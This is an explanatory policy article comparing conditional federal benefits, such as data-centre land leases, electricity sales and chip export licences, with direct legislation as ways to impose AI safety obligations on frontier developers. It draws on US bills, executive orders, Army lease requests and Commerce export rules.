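# Conditional government benefits versus direct regulation as tools for AI safety obligations

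## What a conditional benefit is and how it differs from a legal duty

Governments can get AI companies to take safety measures in two broad ways. A legislature can impose a legal duty, which orders every company of a certain kind to take a measure and punishes those that refuse. Or the government can offer a conditional benefit, such as land for a data centre, an export licence or a contract, to companies that agree to take the measure. American politicians have tried both with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The choice affects which companies carry an obligation and how easily a later government can drop it.

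### One test, as a law and as a lease term

Government testing of new models before release has been drafted both as a condition of a benefit and as a legal duty. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for the legal duty in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require every developer that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would hand over the model's code, training data and weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly would receive a formal report on the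 risks but could still sell the model.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a newer bill that goes further, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on whether the developer had carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Congress has passed neither bill.

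Eight months before the Senate bill, President Biden attached a similar testing condition to leases of federal land. In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for data centres that could train frontier models. Tenants would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, on evaluating the models they developed, ran or stored at the site. The order set no daily fine and no ban on release, and it left the timing of the evaluations open. The condition did not apply to companies that did not lease federal land, or to models that a tenant trained and kept elsewhere.

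### Consent, and two kinds of government power

A safety obligation is a duty on an AI developer to secure, test, document or limit its models, or to report incidents. The two bills would create such obligations by direct regulation, in which a statute or rule imposes a duty on everyone in a defined class, whether or not they want anything from the government. The Senate bill would cover every developer above the computing threshold. The lease relied on a conditional benefit, which is something of value that a government grants only if the recipient accepts stated obligations.

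A conditional benefit differs from a legal duty because its conditions bind only those who accept the benefit. This difference does not depend on whether Congress or the president acts. Congress can also write conditional benefits into statutes, and one bill can contain both tools. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill by Senator Mark Warner that would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and would make tax benefits depend on efficiency and sustainability standards. An operator could avoid the standards by giving up the tax benefit, but would have to make the disclosures either way.

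Some government testing is neither a conditional benefit nor a legal duty, because officials only request it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. President Trump's order sets no penalty for developers who refuse and names no benefit they would lose. It also states that the section on the framework does not authorize compulsory licensing. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

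The government makes laws and bargains under different powers. Sovereign power is its power to command and punish, which private parties do not have. Proprietary power is its power to act as owner, buyer or seller, which courts also call contractual power in cases involving contractors. The Department of Energy could use both. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could demand a model's weights from a company that had never dealt with the department, and the company would face the daily fine if it refused. Under the lease, the Secretary would be a landlord, who can turn a tenant away, sue it for breach or end the lease according to its terms. A private landowner could in principle write the same testing clause into a lease, but could not fine a company with which it had no agreement.

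In practice the distinction is less clear. A White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project described the lease terms as "contractual obligations" that the two departments "will impose", even though the tenant agrees to them. A federal landlord also belongs to the same government that issues permits and enforces the criminal law, so a company may feel less free to refuse its terms than those of an ordinary landowner.

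### Which law outranks which

Any bargain depends on a higher law, because officials can offer only what the law allows. US law ranks its sources, and when two conflict, the higher one prevails.

| Source of law | Who makes it | Who can unmake it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Its framers, and since then usually Congress (two thirds of each house) with three quarters of the states | The same bodies, by amendment |
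| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by two thirds of each house over a veto | Congress, by a later statute; a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Agency rule | An agency, with power that a statute gives it, usually after public comment | The agency, by the same procedure; Congress; a court |
| Executive order | The president alone, with power from the Constitution or a statute | That president or any successor, alone; Congress, within its own powers; a court |
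| Contract term | The agency and the company together | Both together; either one, where the contract or the law allows it; a court |

An agency rule binds the public much as a statute does, while an executive order mainly instructs the president's own departments. A president who dislikes a rule therefore usually cannot revoke it by order and must have the agency go through its procedure again. Congress can control rules even more tightly. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models that need testing, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

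An executive order also cannot give agencies power that Congress has withheld. Biden's lease order required the secretaries of Defense, Energy and the Interior to determine, site by site, whether they had legal authority to offer the land. Order 14409 likewise requires agencies to follow applicable law and stay within the money Congress provides, and it gives nobody a right to sue under the order.

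Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Biden's broad October 2023 order on AI safety ended on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. The lease order lasted a little over six months, from 14 January to 23 July 2025.

A signed contract is more durable than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Revoking an order stops agencies from offering its terms, but does not by itself change an agreement that a company has already signed. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a note by lawyers on Order 14409, similarly says that the order does not by itself override private contract terms, such as developers' own conditions of use. The government office that is party to a contract can still change, however. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported in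 June 2025 that the Commerce Department had turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose listed tasks center on voluntary agreements. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) uses yet another name for the body and expects Congress to ask how its mission has changed.

### When a developer accepts

Because a bargain needs consent, its reach depends on what the other side can get elsewhere. A developer agrees to a condition only if

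benefit > cost of compliance + value of the best alternative

The alternative is on the right-hand side because a developer that signs gives it up. The benefit in Biden's lease offer was mostly speed and access to sites. Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, spoke of sites where companies could build "at speed and scale", while the order required tenants to pay fair market value for the land and cover the costs of the project.

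The following numbers are invented. Suppose a federal site is ready a year before the best private site that Developer A can find. Over its life, after rent and construction, the federal site is worth $1,200 million to A, and the private one is worth $900 million because of the delay. The federal lease requires government tests, which cost A $100 million in staff time, security work and slower releases. The federal site is therefore worth $1,100 million after testing, $200 million more than the private one, so A signs the lease. The government could raise the cost of the tests to almost $300 million and A would still sign.

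Developer B has the same plans and costs, but its private site will be ready only two months after the federal one, so that site is worth $1,150 million to B. Refusing the lease also saves B $100 million in compliance costs. The total, $1,250 million, is more than the federal site is worth, so B refuses the lease and trains its models on private land with no testing duty. On these figures, the lease secures tests only from developers whose next best site would be ready more than four months after the federal one.

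Doubt about whether the government will keep the benefit in place makes the bargain worth even less. Suppose A sees a one-in-four chance that a new administration withdraws the site midway, leaving A with a late start elsewhere worth $700 million. The federal site is then worth $1,075 million on average, and A's margin falls from $200 million to $75 million. If the chance of withdrawal exceeds 40%, A refuses as well.

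The government can respond by easing the tests or by adding to the benefit, such as with faster permits. It could also make the alternative worse, such as by slowing approvals for private sites, but then the condition begins to resemble a legal duty. A statute makes the alternative worse directly. Under the Senate bill, B could not avoid the tests by moving to private land, and skipping them for a year would bring at least $365 million in fines, while compliance would cost $100 million.

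The developers with poor alternatives to federal land may not be the ones with dangerous models. They are probably less likely to have them, since the companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford to look for land in many places. A testing clause in a federal lease could therefore cover the second tier and miss the leaders, unless federal land offers something that even the leaders cannot buy elsewhere.

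### What a bargain saves and what it costs

The argument for bargaining is that a government can secure safety obligations without a new statute, because it already has the authority to lease, license and buy. But developers with good alternatives stay out, and a later president can stop offering the terms. How far the argument holds in practice is an empirical question that depends partly on how likely a statute is.

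Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December 2026 that states were still regulating AI "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that the FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill on frontier models, is under revision. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Crowell & Moring see openings for bipartisan bills but call the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

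Statutes also have limits, which slightly narrows the difference between the two tools. The Senate bill would not cover developers below its computing threshold, and its programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is still much longer than the six months Biden's lease order lasted.

Conditional benefits do not inherently favour safety. A government can make a benefit depend on more testing or on less regulation, and the Trump administration has done the latter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in BEAD, a federal programme of grants for internet access. A state that wants those funds has a reason to weaken its AI laws or pass none.

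A president can also drop a safety term and keep giving benefits. The July 2025 order that revoked Biden's lease terms also launched an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, grants and tax incentives (Federal Register, 2025). Military customers can press developers to relax limits the developers set themselves. According to the lawyers' note on Order 14409, broad "no military use" terms will probably become harder to keep when defence customers want access. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions that the administration banned the developer Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, months before Order 14409, in a dispute over contract terms.

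## The government as landlord and seller of power

Biden's testing condition was to be one term of a federal lease. A lease goes through many steps before a company signs it, so officials have several chances to add or omit a safety obligation.

### The steps of a federal lease

An agency first needs a statute that lets it lease the land. It then chooses a site, publishes a request for proposals, selects a bidder and signs a lease. Afterwards it checks on the tenant, and it can end the lease or claim compensation if the tenant defaults.

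In January 2026 the Army invited bids for data centres at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, on 50-year leases. The Department of the Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* (2026) came with a sample lease. Companies accepted its terms by submitting a proposal, and the Army ruled out further negotiation over the substantive clauses. An agency that leases land this way has to write any safety obligation into the sample lease before bidding opens. Every bidder then faces the same duty and can allow for its cost in the rent it offers.

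In March the Army picked two firms for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The investment firm Carlyle would negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, would negotiate for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army called the deal "not yet final" and said the talks would settle "lease and other terms", so the fixed clauses may have been more negotiable than the January request suggested.

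After signing a lease, the agency keeps more control over the site than most private landlords do. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, list inspection rights and a duty to restore the land at the end of the term, and note that both are usually more limited in private ground leases. They also warn that developers working under federal agreements must certify many facts to the government. A false or incomplete certification can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a federal anti-fraud statute, or a ban on federal contracting. If a lease required a tenant to certify that it had secured its model weights, a tenant that did so falsely could face these penalties as well as lose the site.

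Under a newer Army request for lease proposals, the tenant must, before disturbing any land, post a bond or letter of credit for the cost of dismantling the project, which protects the Army if the tenant defaults on that duty. An independent engineer sets the amount, and it is reviewed every five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). The Army could ask for a similar bond to back a security duty, though the cost of a stolen model is much harder to estimate than the cost of demolition.

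### What the leasing statutes allow

Officials have the clearest authority to set safety terms when they lease military land. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, a military secretary may lease land that the service does not currently need, on terms the secretary considers good for the national defence or the public interest. Officials could easily justify requiring tenants to protect model weights from foreign spies as a defence measure, but they would have to rely on the public interest to require tests for harms unrelated to defence. Constitutional limits, including the tests that courts apply to conditions on land use, could narrow this discretion.

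The same statute requires the tenant to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. The Army therefore cannot offer below-market rent in return for model tests, and has to attract tenants with speed, security or location. A lawyer might argue that the tests count as payment in kind, since the permitted forms of payment include services related to activities on the leased property. But most of the other permitted forms are construction, maintenance and equipment, and a court could read "services" to mean only work of that kind.

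By default, a military lease lasts no more than five years and the secretary can revoke it at any time. The secretary can lengthen the term or give up the right to revoke after finding that doing so would promote the national defence or serve the public interest. A secretary who keeps the right can respond to a new danger without proving a breach, by telling the tenant to accept new tests or leave. But lenders will be wary of a data centre that its landlord can close at will, and the tenant will value the site less, as Developer A did in the earlier example.

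A secretary who gives up the right to terminate a lease makes the site more valuable but may then need the tenant's consent to any new duty. In a 50-year lease, the duties agreed at signing would have to suit models that nobody has yet built. The Army seems to want to keep its right to terminate. Holland & Knight report that, in its newest request, the Army says it will generally reject financing that restricts that right.

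The Energy Department's authority is less clear on this point. According to Doran and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act let it lease land that it acquired for atomic energy purposes. It must first evaluate its mission needs, the environmental effects and the interests of local communities and tribes, among other things, but nothing they list concerns a tenant's AI models. One argument for a safety term in the lease is that a landlord with a nuclear security mission has good reason to care what a tenant builds on its land. But a general power to lease land does not obviously make the department a regulator of its tenants' products.

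The Interior Department mostly grants companies rights of way, which are permissions to use land for a stated purpose. Under Biden's order, it was to find sites for clean power plants, whose operators would have no AI models to test. Trump's order directs Interior and Energy to offer authorizations for data-centre projects, with Interior acting under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act. Neither order directs Interior to attach conditions about AI models to its authorizations.

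### What Biden ordered, and who had to agree to it

Section 4 of Executive Order 14141 treated bids, the choice of winners and the final lease separately. This matters because a company does not have to keep a promise in its bid unless the lease includes it. The table summarises the text in the Federal Register.

| Subject | What bidders had to submit | What officials had to consider | What the lease had to contain |
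|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Proposed "lab-security measures", including rules on access for staff and materials | The measures and the bidder's ability to carry them out | Technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, covering model weights |
| Model evaluation | A plan for frontier training at the site | Plans for high-quality training | A memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations |
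| Labour | A plan for high labour standards | Prevailing wages, apprentices and agreements with unions | No listed term |
| Power | No separate plan listed | Energy efficiency and effects on other customers' bills | New clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour |

The security term covered weights that a company developed at the site or in the course of work there, so a tenant could not clearly escape the standards by copying the finished model to another data centre. The order did not set the standards itself but required the Commerce Department to identify suitable ones and keep developing guidelines for frontier training. A lease that refers to outside standards can keep up with new threats better than one that lists fixed measures, although a tenant may be reluctant to accept standards it has not yet seen.

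The evaluation term was weaker because it relied on a memorandum of understanding, which companies and agencies often use to record intentions without creating enforceable duties. A tenant that refused to sign would have breached its lease, but one that signed and then cooperated slowly might not have, unless the lease also required it to do what the memorandum described. A separate term called for regular joint assessments of the national security implications of models developed on the site, and for tenants to offer the government access to those models on terms no worse than market rates.

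The order required the two secretaries to include these lease terms only as far as their legal authority allowed and as they judged consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest. A secretary who thought the testing term would drive away the best bidders could have argued for leaving it out. Besides setting lease terms, the order gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue regulations, with penalties, on protecting computing hardware at data centres on Defense land. Companies would have become subject to those penalties by choosing to lease there, so this part of the order combined a conditional benefit with direct regulation.

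Biden's order required each department to look for at least three sites by 28 February 2025, open the competition by 31 March and announce any winners by 30 June. Tenants were to aim to start construction by 1 January 2026. The order took effect six days before Biden left office, so his successor's officials were responsible for almost every important deadline.

### The replacement order

Trump revoked Biden's order after 190 days through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order supports large data-centre projects and the factories and power equipment they need. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. None of these criteria depends on how the sponsor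 secures or tests its models.

The order still leaves officials free to ask for such measures. It directs the Secretary of Defense to lease land "subject to security and force protection considerations" and to follow 10 U.S.C. 2667, which allows a wide choice of lease terms. Revocation removed the instruction to seek safety obligations but left the legal power to seek them on military land. A secretary could still insist on a testing clause in an Army lease without a new executive order.

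### What current projects require

The main federal data-centre projects announced in 2026 were at different stages when the government made them public.

| Site | Company | Announced | Stage at the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | Consortium led by SoftBank, with the utility American Electric Power | March 2026 | Partnership announced |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | March 2026 | Exclusive negotiations |
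| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | March 2026 | Exclusive negotiations |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | July 2026 | Lease negotiations |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield | July 2026 | Company selected |
| Nine Army bases | None yet | November 2026 | Bids due 18 January 2027 |

All of these announcements came after Trump revoked the Biden terms. The Savannah River competition also began after the revocation. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* dates the request for proposals to September 2025. It also reports that selecting Amentum, an engineering contractor, was not a final lease award, and that any agreement still depended on negotiations, permits, and safety and security reviews. Those reviews concern the project in general, and the article mentions no review of AI models.

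The published notices and descriptions of these projects contain no duty to test AI models, to protect their weights specifically or to report incidents involving them. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), an earlier offer of land at five bases, contains no such duties either. It required at least $500 million in spending and more than 100 megawatts of new demand, and asked for cash rent. If a project included a power plant, the Air Force also wanted the first right to its electricity. A final lease can contain more than a notice does, so it could still include duties concerning AI models. But an agency that wanted such duties would have reason to tell bidders early, because they would affect bidders' costs.

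The closest existing terms concern cybersecurity. According to Holland & Knight, the lease for the nine bases will include federal rules on defence information, government information systems and the industrial control systems that run equipment. These rules could indirectly protect a model's weights if the weights are stored on a covered system, but the lease might not require a commercial developer to protect models it keeps on separate systems.

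The agencies demand much less on AI models than on other subjects. On the nine bases, a tenant must supply the base with backup power within one hour of a grid failure and keep it running for at least 14 days. The Army will not evaluate a proposal that does not meet this requirement, and the tenant must demonstrate the backup system at the start and at least once a year afterwards. Tenants must be American companies under majority domestic ownership, and the Army reviews each proposal for foreign influence. An annual test with a clear pass mark is therefore already an ordinary lease term, though it applies to backup power and not to AI models.

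The agencies' stated aims help explain the choice. According to the January request, the Army wanted the greatest possible financial return from spare land. A testing clause would probably lower that return, since bidders would offer less rent to cover its cost. Other officials wanted the data centres mainly for military computing power. Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* describes the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects as giving developers land in exchange for access to computing power. An agency that wants rent or computing power has little reason to bargain over the safety of commercial models unless a president or Congress tells it to.

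### Tenants that do not build models

Even a strict safety clause might not bind frontier developers, because most of the companies in the table are investors, builders or utilities. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reports that Brookfield, an asset manager, was still discussing the use of the Paducah data centre with commercial partners when the Energy Department announced the project. The company that trains a model there may therefore have no contract with the department. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (Department of Energy, 2026), opens by citing about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

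Biden's order allowed one company to own a data centre while another operated it. Its evaluation term applied to companies "owning or operating" the data centre, even where the models belonged to someone else. But an owner that rents out servers cannot give the government access to a customer's model unless the customer agrees. A workable lease would have to require the tenant to put the evaluation duty into its customer contracts and to stop serving customers who refuse. The Energy Department would then rely on a firm such as Brookfield to enforce a safety obligation against its best customers.

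This makes lease terms weaker still compared with direct regulation. A statute can bind the developer directly, whoever owns the building, but a lease term would reach the developer through at least one extra contract, and each company in between has a commercial reason to interpret the duty loosely.

### How much bargaining power the land gives

*U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the results of the 2025 requests as mixed. It reports that developers appeared wary of leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and security rules when they could find comparable private sites. A model-testing clause would have given them another reason to refuse. This is some evidence for the earlier argument that federal land alone gives the government limited leverage over the strongest companies, though the article does not report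 how many developers turned the offers down or why.

The balance may be shifting because private sites have become harder to use. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centres, counted nearly $64 billion of projects delayed or cancelled by local opposition, according to Task & Purpose. National Law Review suggests that military bases may now attract developers because they reduce exposure to local land-use restrictions and make approvals more predictable. If so, a tenant would accept heavier conditions than it would have in 2025. The advantage is limited, however, because the new request still requires data-centre developers to assess local opposition and explain how they would address it.

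The federal government also has exclusive legislative jurisdiction over some of the bases, which may limit the rules that state and local governments can apply there. Moving onto federal land can therefore remove obligations as well as add them. A state rule about operating the data centre might no longer apply, but a state law regulating the developer's conduct elsewhere would not necessarily stop applying because the developer rents servers on a base.

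### Selling electricity

Power could be a stronger lever than land, since a data centre cannot run without it. The federal government sells electricity through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation in the Southeast, and through the Bonneville and Western Area power administrations, which sell power mainly from federal dams in the West. Much of this electricity goes first to local utilities, and Bonneville and Western must give preference to public bodies and cooperatives. A data centre may therefore buy its power from a city or cooperative utility, in which case a federal safety term would need to pass through that utility.

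A power seller's terms for a large customer usually cover how much electricity it may take, when it must cut back and who pays for new lines. These terms protect the grid and other customers. A duty to test AI models has no such connection to the supply of electricity, so the seller would need authority in its governing statute to refuse or end service over it. Disconnecting a data centre would also be a drastic response to a late safety report, and it would cost the seller revenue.

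The government does not sell the power at the current federal sites. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* reports that at Paducah, NextEra Energy will build and own up to 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Big Rivers Electric will provide wholesale service, and Jackson Purchase Energy, a cooperative, will deliver the power. State regulators must approve the service agreement, according to WTOP News. Kentucky's utility regulators would therefore have more say over the electricity contract than the federal landlord, but approving the power supply gives them no evident role in testing models.

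Data-centre companies are willing to accept expensive conditions to get power quickly. For the Ohio project, SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, committed $4.2 billion towards new high-voltage transmission lines that American Electric Power will build. The Paducah partners promise to pay for generation built specifically for their project and to protect other customers from its costs. The terms companies have accepted so far mostly address public complaints about electricity bills.

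On the Army bases, the government is closer to a customer for power than a seller. The tenant generates electricity, finds its own commercial buyers and supplies emergency power to the base as part of the rent. Because the Army has no electricity to sell, it cannot set conditions on the supply. Its remaining leverage comes from the lease and from its right to approve any transfer of the project to another owner.

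## The government as licensor: export licences and permits

When the government licenses exports, it uses its sovereign power. The law forbids the shipment until the government permits it, and no private party could impose such a ban. A chipmaker that dislikes the licence terms therefore has no other licensor to turn to, whereas a company that dislikes the Army's lease terms can look for private land. The licence still looks like a bargain because the applicant asks for something and accepts obligations to get it.

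Developers A and B faced a different calculation over federal land, where the government competed with other landlords. A chipmaker that refuses a licence's conditions must sell to somebody else or not at all. The threat of withholding a licence is weaker when chips are scarce, since a company that can sell its whole output to American customers loses little by giving up a licence for China.

### How a chip export licence works

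The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods, software and technology and require a licence to send them abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and publishes review policies that vary by item and destination. BIS normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial and grants them under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, it commits to neither outcome.

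The exporter files an application that describes the chip, the buyer and the intended use. Under BIS's regulations, officials examine the item and its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. They may consult other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. The U.S. Code includes a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days.

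If officials approve the sale, the licence can carry conditions, such as limits on resale or a duty to report deliveries. Some conditions require the exporter to obtain promises from a foreign buyer, whom US courts may struggle to reach. Exporters must also keep records for five years.

A wilful violation of the export rules is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also revoke the licence and bar the company from exporting. The civil fine on a $500 million shipment could reach $1 billion. At the Senate testing bill's minimum rate of $1 million a day, a developer would have to be in violation for 1,000 days to owe that much.

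### Why BIS can write conditions quickly

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to propose a rule and consider public comments before adopting it, and lets affected companies challenge the result in court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts work under the Export Control Reform Act from both the rulemaking and the court-review provisions, with two exceptions. One covers civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The exemption from court review predates AI policy; a National Academies Press volume describes the same protection in the Export Administration Act of 1979.

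BIS can change export rules in weeks. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The rule setting conditions for those sales took effect 38 days later, on 15 January 2026, without first being proposed for public comment.

An exporter could probably still bring a constitutional claim, since section 4821 does not mention them. A company facing a penalty could also argue in its defence that BIS exceeded its authority under the Act, whose main purposes are national security and foreign policy. Duties to protect model weights or to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons fit those purposes easily, but a duty to test for biased hiring advice would be much harder to justify.

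### Security terms in the AI Diffusion rule

The most ambitious attempt to use these powers came in the last week of the Biden administration, a day before the president signed his lease order. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. It offered exceptions and larger allowances to recipients that met its terms, so the benefit was relief from restrictions the government had itself imposed.

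The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The last column of the table uses that figure to convert the rule's main limits into a number of H200s.

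| Recipient | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country outside the allied group, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One "national" validated operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A data-centre operator could become a validated end user by applying to BIS and agreeing to security terms. By 2027 a validated operator could have installed more than six times the default allowance for an entire country. BIS set these limits to keep each operator's computing clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

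Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed allies could apply for a "universal" status covering sites around the world. Those granted it could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside that group of countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

In return, according to the cybersecurity firm Coalfire, validated operators had to meet federal security controls at the "FedRAMP High" level in their data centres, have an outside assessor attest to compliance every year, and have a layered system for assessing threats and weaknesses. The government uses FedRAMP High for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

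The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold the Senate testing bill later used. It exempted published weights, along with closed models trained with less computation than needed to match the best published model. BIS argued that slowing the spread of weights would leave time to understand each generation's risks and develop safety measures. But neither the summary nor the control text required a developer to pass a safety evaluation to get a licence. The rule mainly targeted theft and diversion to hostile countries.

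Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Because BIS never enforced the terms, there is no evidence of how many operators would have accepted them.

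### Terms for H200 sales to China

In January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed its policy of presuming that it would deny licences to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews applications case by case if the exporter certifies a list of facts. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

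Several of the certifications protect American supply. Exports must not delay orders from US customers, and for each product, the computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

Other terms resemble safety obligations more closely. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It must describe the buyer's physical security and procedures for checking customers, and list intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The licence can also restrict models later trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of those models to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

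The rule also requires an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States to check a sample from each shipment before export against the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. These tests measure the chip's performance, not a model's behaviour, but BIS could use the same arrangement for model evaluations, with private testers doing the work and the government deciding who qualifies.

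The exporter has to vouch for much of this on behalf of a Chinese customer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It will be able to check American shipping records more easily than security inside a Chinese data centre.

### Rented chips and the Gulf

A Chinese company can try to get around US limits on chip exports by renting computing power in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets this practice. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence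 or "face future export restrictions".

The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will presume that an exporter knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients there are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS monthly.

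The new duty moves export control closer to direct regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it applies to whoever possesses the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. Such an operator may never have applied to the US government for anything.

WilmerHale also doubts that the Act authorizes every part of the rule. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS still issued the rule, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Companies that share WilmerHale's doubts have fewer ways to challenge the rule because of the exemption from ordinary court review.

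The US government has struck a more selective bargain over chip sales to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A year later the remote-access rule imposed a licence requirement on the Emirates but exempted transactions involving only preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Preapproval lets BIS reward good security, much as validated status would have under the Diffusion rule.

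### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 the administration also sought 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from sales of less powerful chips to China in exchange for licences. Trump's December announcement raised the figure to 25% for the H200. These payments do not reduce the risk of selling the chips to China, so they raise the question of how far a licence condition can depart from the purpose of the licence.

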